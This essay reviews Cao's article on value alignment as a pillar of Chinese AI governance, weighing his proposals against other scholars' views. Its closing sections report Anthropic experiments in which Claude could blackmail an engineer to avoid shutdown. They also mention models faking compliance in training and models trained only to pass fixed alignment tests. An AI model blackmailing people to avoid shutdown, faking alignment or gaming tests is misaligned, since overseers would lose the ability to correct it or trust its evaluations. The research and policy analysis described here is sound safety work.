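Cao doesn't think committees and published principles are enough. He makes this case in *From Principle to Practice*, an article in volume 26 of the *German Law Journal*. In the abstract, which Shenzhen University's law school posted in May 2026, he argues that Chinese AI governance often relies on reactive enforcement and external compliance, and that value alignment should become a "strategic pillar" of that governance.

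### Four weaknesses

Cao's main complaint is that companies don't carry their ethical principles through to their products. A company can promise to be fair and people-centred, but fairness in an algorithm is hard to measure, and few people outside the company try. Regulators mostly act after a system has caused harm or produced banned content. Until then they rely on companies to declare their own compliance, so an algorithm can stay biased without anyone intending it. Ethics review should help because a committee sees a project early, but the committee works mainly from documents. Under the 2026 AI measures, the applicant describes its testing methods, and the procedure has no step in which the committee tests the model itself.

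Cao also finds the rules fragmented. Writing them one technology at a time leaves gaps, so they might not cover an autonomous agent that doesn't belong to any single field. China still has no general AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

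Some Chinese scholars see this as a strength. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended small, fast and targeted rules in *China Daily*, arguing that they keep pace with the technology and leave room for innovation. She too expects a more comprehensive legal framework eventually, so she and Cao disagree mostly about timing. His complaint also applies less since the 2026 AI measures, which cover AI in general, whatever the product.

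Cao's third criticism is that many companies, he suspects, treat ethics as a formality. They publish a charter because of outside pressure and leave it to the policy or public relations staff. He thinks the real test is whether ethics changes what engineers build and where the company invests. He cites analyses that found Chinese AI companies had published less research on safety and alignment than Western ones. This is fairly weak evidence, since a company can do such research without publishing it.

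Finally, companies file their algorithms and security assessments with regulators in private, so the public can't tell whether a system respects users' rights or only meets the legal minimum. SenseTime's internal review is similarly opaque, because the company doesn't disclose how many products its reviewers have refused.

Cao also has doubts about ethics review itself, which he groups with laws and checklists as tools that may be too slow and too coarse to manage an advanced model's behaviour in real time. The review timetable supports his concern about speed, since a committee can take weeks to decide and may not look again for months, while an agent can act thousands of times a day.

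Ma (2026), in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, makes a similar criticism. She argues that reviewers inherited a fairly static framework from biomedical research and tend to reduce it to a checklist that they apply once. She gives the example of a company that has no further duty after removing the identifying details from personal data, although someone may later identify the people by combining the data with another dataset. The Chinese rules as written do require follow-up checks, so "once" is too strong. Ma would continue the review throughout a technology's life and reopen it whenever monitoring showed that a key measure had crossed a set threshold. Cao would rather build models that need less supervision.

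### What Cao would add

Cao describes two main methods developers use to align a model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. In the other method, which the American company Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, a second model judges the main model's answers against them, and the developers use those judgements in training. Cao's governance proposals would push companies to align their models and let other people see the results. He words most of these proposals as possibilities, so the last column is partly interpretation.

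| Proposal | Who would act | What they would check | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader review boards | Companies and research labs | Ethical and alignment problems in new AI products | Partly. Sensitive fields already need a committee, and Cao would consider a duty for public-sector and consumer AI |
| Alignment as a criterion of review | Review boards, using developers' tests | Whether the model behaves according to stated values | Yes at first, through guidelines |
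| Alignment reports | Developers of the most advanced AI, reporting to a regulator | The tests they ran and how they keep the model within ethical limits | No |
| Published model specifications | Developers | Whether the model's behaviour matches the published description | Yes |
| Outside audits | Experts from a university or research lab | Whether a powerful model meets agreed criteria before wide release | Yes |
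| Shenzhen's alignment standard | The city's standard-setters, then developers | How developers align pre-trained models | Probably |

Cao would have review boards include ethicists, sociologists and lawyers, and "maybe" community representatives. The 2023 Measures already require most of this, so his proposal mainly adds the sociologists and community representatives. If a board were reviewing a companionship chatbot, they might think of loneliness and dependence before an engineer would. Much would depend on who chose the community representatives, because a company is unlikely to choose people who would challenge it.

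Making alignment a criterion would fill a gap in the 2026 AI measures concerning a model's learned values. Developers would assess alignment while building the model and simulate its worst behaviour, for instance by having testers try to provoke it. The board would judge the results. To make this compulsory, Cao suggests that the authorities could ask for an alignment analysis in the algorithm filings that companies already make, or that a future AI law could require an assessment before release.

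Alignment reports would resemble the reports on risk controls that financial firms submit. Cao also suggests a new AI safety and ethics commission with the power to audit high-risk systems and, if necessary, inspect their source code. This is the most demanding idea on his list, though inspectors would learn little from source code. A model's values lie in billions of learned numbers, so the commission would need to run the model and test it.

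A model specification sets out how a developer intends its model to behave, including the model's limits and the values behind them. Cao's two main examples, both American, are OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. Researchers and users can test a model against its published specification.

Cao suggests outside audits, an idea he calls "somewhat radical". Companies would invite auditors, or form a consortium whose members agreed to let neutral experts test very powerful models before release. He admits that competition makes such agreements difficult.

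The Shenzhen standard is the furthest along. According to Cao, the city is developing a "Technical Framework for Value Alignment of Pre-trained AI Models", China's first technical standard on the subject. Other local standards suggest that it will be voluntary. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *2024 年深圳市地方标准计划项目汇总表*, a list of planned standards that doesn't include this one, has 195 projects. All are recommendations except one, which limits air pollution. Companies also help write the standards, and Tencent led one project on the list and helped draft two others.

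### Would voluntary measures be enough?

Zhao agrees with Cao that ethics reviews in China are often a formality, but thinks this is because nobody has settled what a review is for. Ethical norms aren't legally binding, so a committee can only judge whether an innovation is reasonable, and its judgement needs something else to give it force. Zhao would therefore have the authorities take committees' findings into account, together with security risk assessments, when deciding what to do about a project. Zhao would also make review committees compulsory only in sensitive fields, and concentrate reviews on new uses of AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and large technology companies that act as gatekeepers.

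Zhao's argument is a useful correction to Cao, because adding sociologists and another criterion won't make a review less of a formality if nothing happens when a project does badly. It also points to a sensible division of labour: technical specialists test the model, the committee judges whether the results are acceptable, and a regulator acts on the test results and the committee's judgment.

The committee would still have plenty to do. The legal scholar Li Xueyao (2024) argues in *人工智能伦理的法律性质* that turning AI ethics into law depends partly on whether developers can embed a moral rule in the technology. Developers can easily build in a rule to delete personal data after a month, but not a rule to respect human dignity, which people would still have to argue about case by case.

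A company can also go through the whole process for show. Yang and Du (2025), in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, examine ethics washing, in which a company makes unproven or misleading ethical claims to look responsible. They explain it mainly by incentives. Real safeguards cost money and may not work. Consumers and regulators want reassurance, but they know much less about the product than the company does, and checking its claims is expensive. Appearing ethical is a cheaper way to reassure them, and there are so many sets of principles that a company can adopt whichever one fits what it already does. Yang and Du are also suspicious of ethics committees, since many technology companies have set them up but little is publicly known about how they work or what they achieve.

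Their remedies overlap with Cao's. They want companies to disclose how they design and test products, as far as trade secrets allow. They also want third-party supervision, better public education and legal provisions on testing and traceability.

Cao's voluntary measures address only part of this problem. The public would learn more from a specification and an outside audit, but a company has less reason to volunteer if it has more to hide. It could also publish a good specification that its model doesn't follow, or choose a lenient auditor. Cao would also encourage companies with awards for "trusted AI". These come close to the incentive Yang and Du blame, because they reward a company for looking ethical.

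His compulsory measures are better. Besides the alignment reports, he suggests that when an automated decision harms someone, the company should have to prove that its system relied only on permitted factors. That would make checking the company's responsibility instead of the user's, as it should be. However, the alignment reports would go to regulators, and unless someone published them, oversight would stay as closed as Cao says it is now.

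Cao's years at Tencent may have influenced his trust in self-regulation. He counts on leading companies to set a good example, and in many of his proposals he asks companies to pledge, share or invite. But he also writes that companies may not give up profit for ethics unless someone compels them or it also wins users' trust, and he warns that a scandal would bring heavier regulation. He declared no competing interests for the article. The incentives that Yang and Du describe are a better reason to doubt the voluntary measures than his career is.

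### Can anyone check alignment?

Compulsory measures need a test that works, but Cao admits that evaluating alignment is still very hard. Countries and organisations define ethical AI differently. No single set of tests covers fairness, safety and robustness in every setting. Evaluators have few datasets or tools and depend heavily on manual work.

A review board would also need to know whose values to check for. Cao concedes that there is no consensus on this and wants wider public participation. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write a model's principles. In China the state would supply many of the values. Cao describes the requirement in the generative AI rules to respect "mainstream values" as effectively an alignment mandate. According to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of a draft standard on training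 data, the drafters count censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety and security. China issued a final version in April 2025. An alignment review based on standards like this could reward a model for avoiding political criticism as well as discrimination, and a single overall score would not distinguish the two. A published specification would at least let users see which limits are political.

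Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, argue that current value alignment has structural problems, partly because it treats AI too simply as a tool. They would keep value alignment but base it on treating people and AI as two balanced subjects, aligned in identity, ways of understanding and life cycle. They also warn that AI may start to pass values to people, beginning with systems that deceive people about their values. The later stages they describe are speculative, but Cao also worries that a model may deceive people by appearing to comply during training while keeping conflicting goals.

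Experiments at Anthropic show that a good test score can be misleading even without deception. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which Claude could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing an assistant that declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on examples like the test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

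The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test score as much as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model trained on them did better on a broader assessment. The researchers concluded that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating the behaviour.

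These results support Cao's belief that developers can build principles into a model. They also give reason for caution about the standards and filings he proposes. If regulators published a fixed alignment test, companies could treat it as a box to tick, training models to pass without much changing how they behave in other situations. Auditors would need tests that the developer hadn't seen, set in situations unlike the training material. Even then, a pass would be weak evidence that a model has no rare, serious failures. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

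A Chinese company that copied the successful methods might not get the same results. Kutasov and colleagues developed the methods with Anthropic's own training systems and tests, and they warn that undocumented details may matter or that other organisations' models may respond differently. For now, a Chinese ethics committee could reasonably treat alignment results as one piece of evidence about a model, but it would still have to ask how the company plans to monitor the model after release and who can switch it off.
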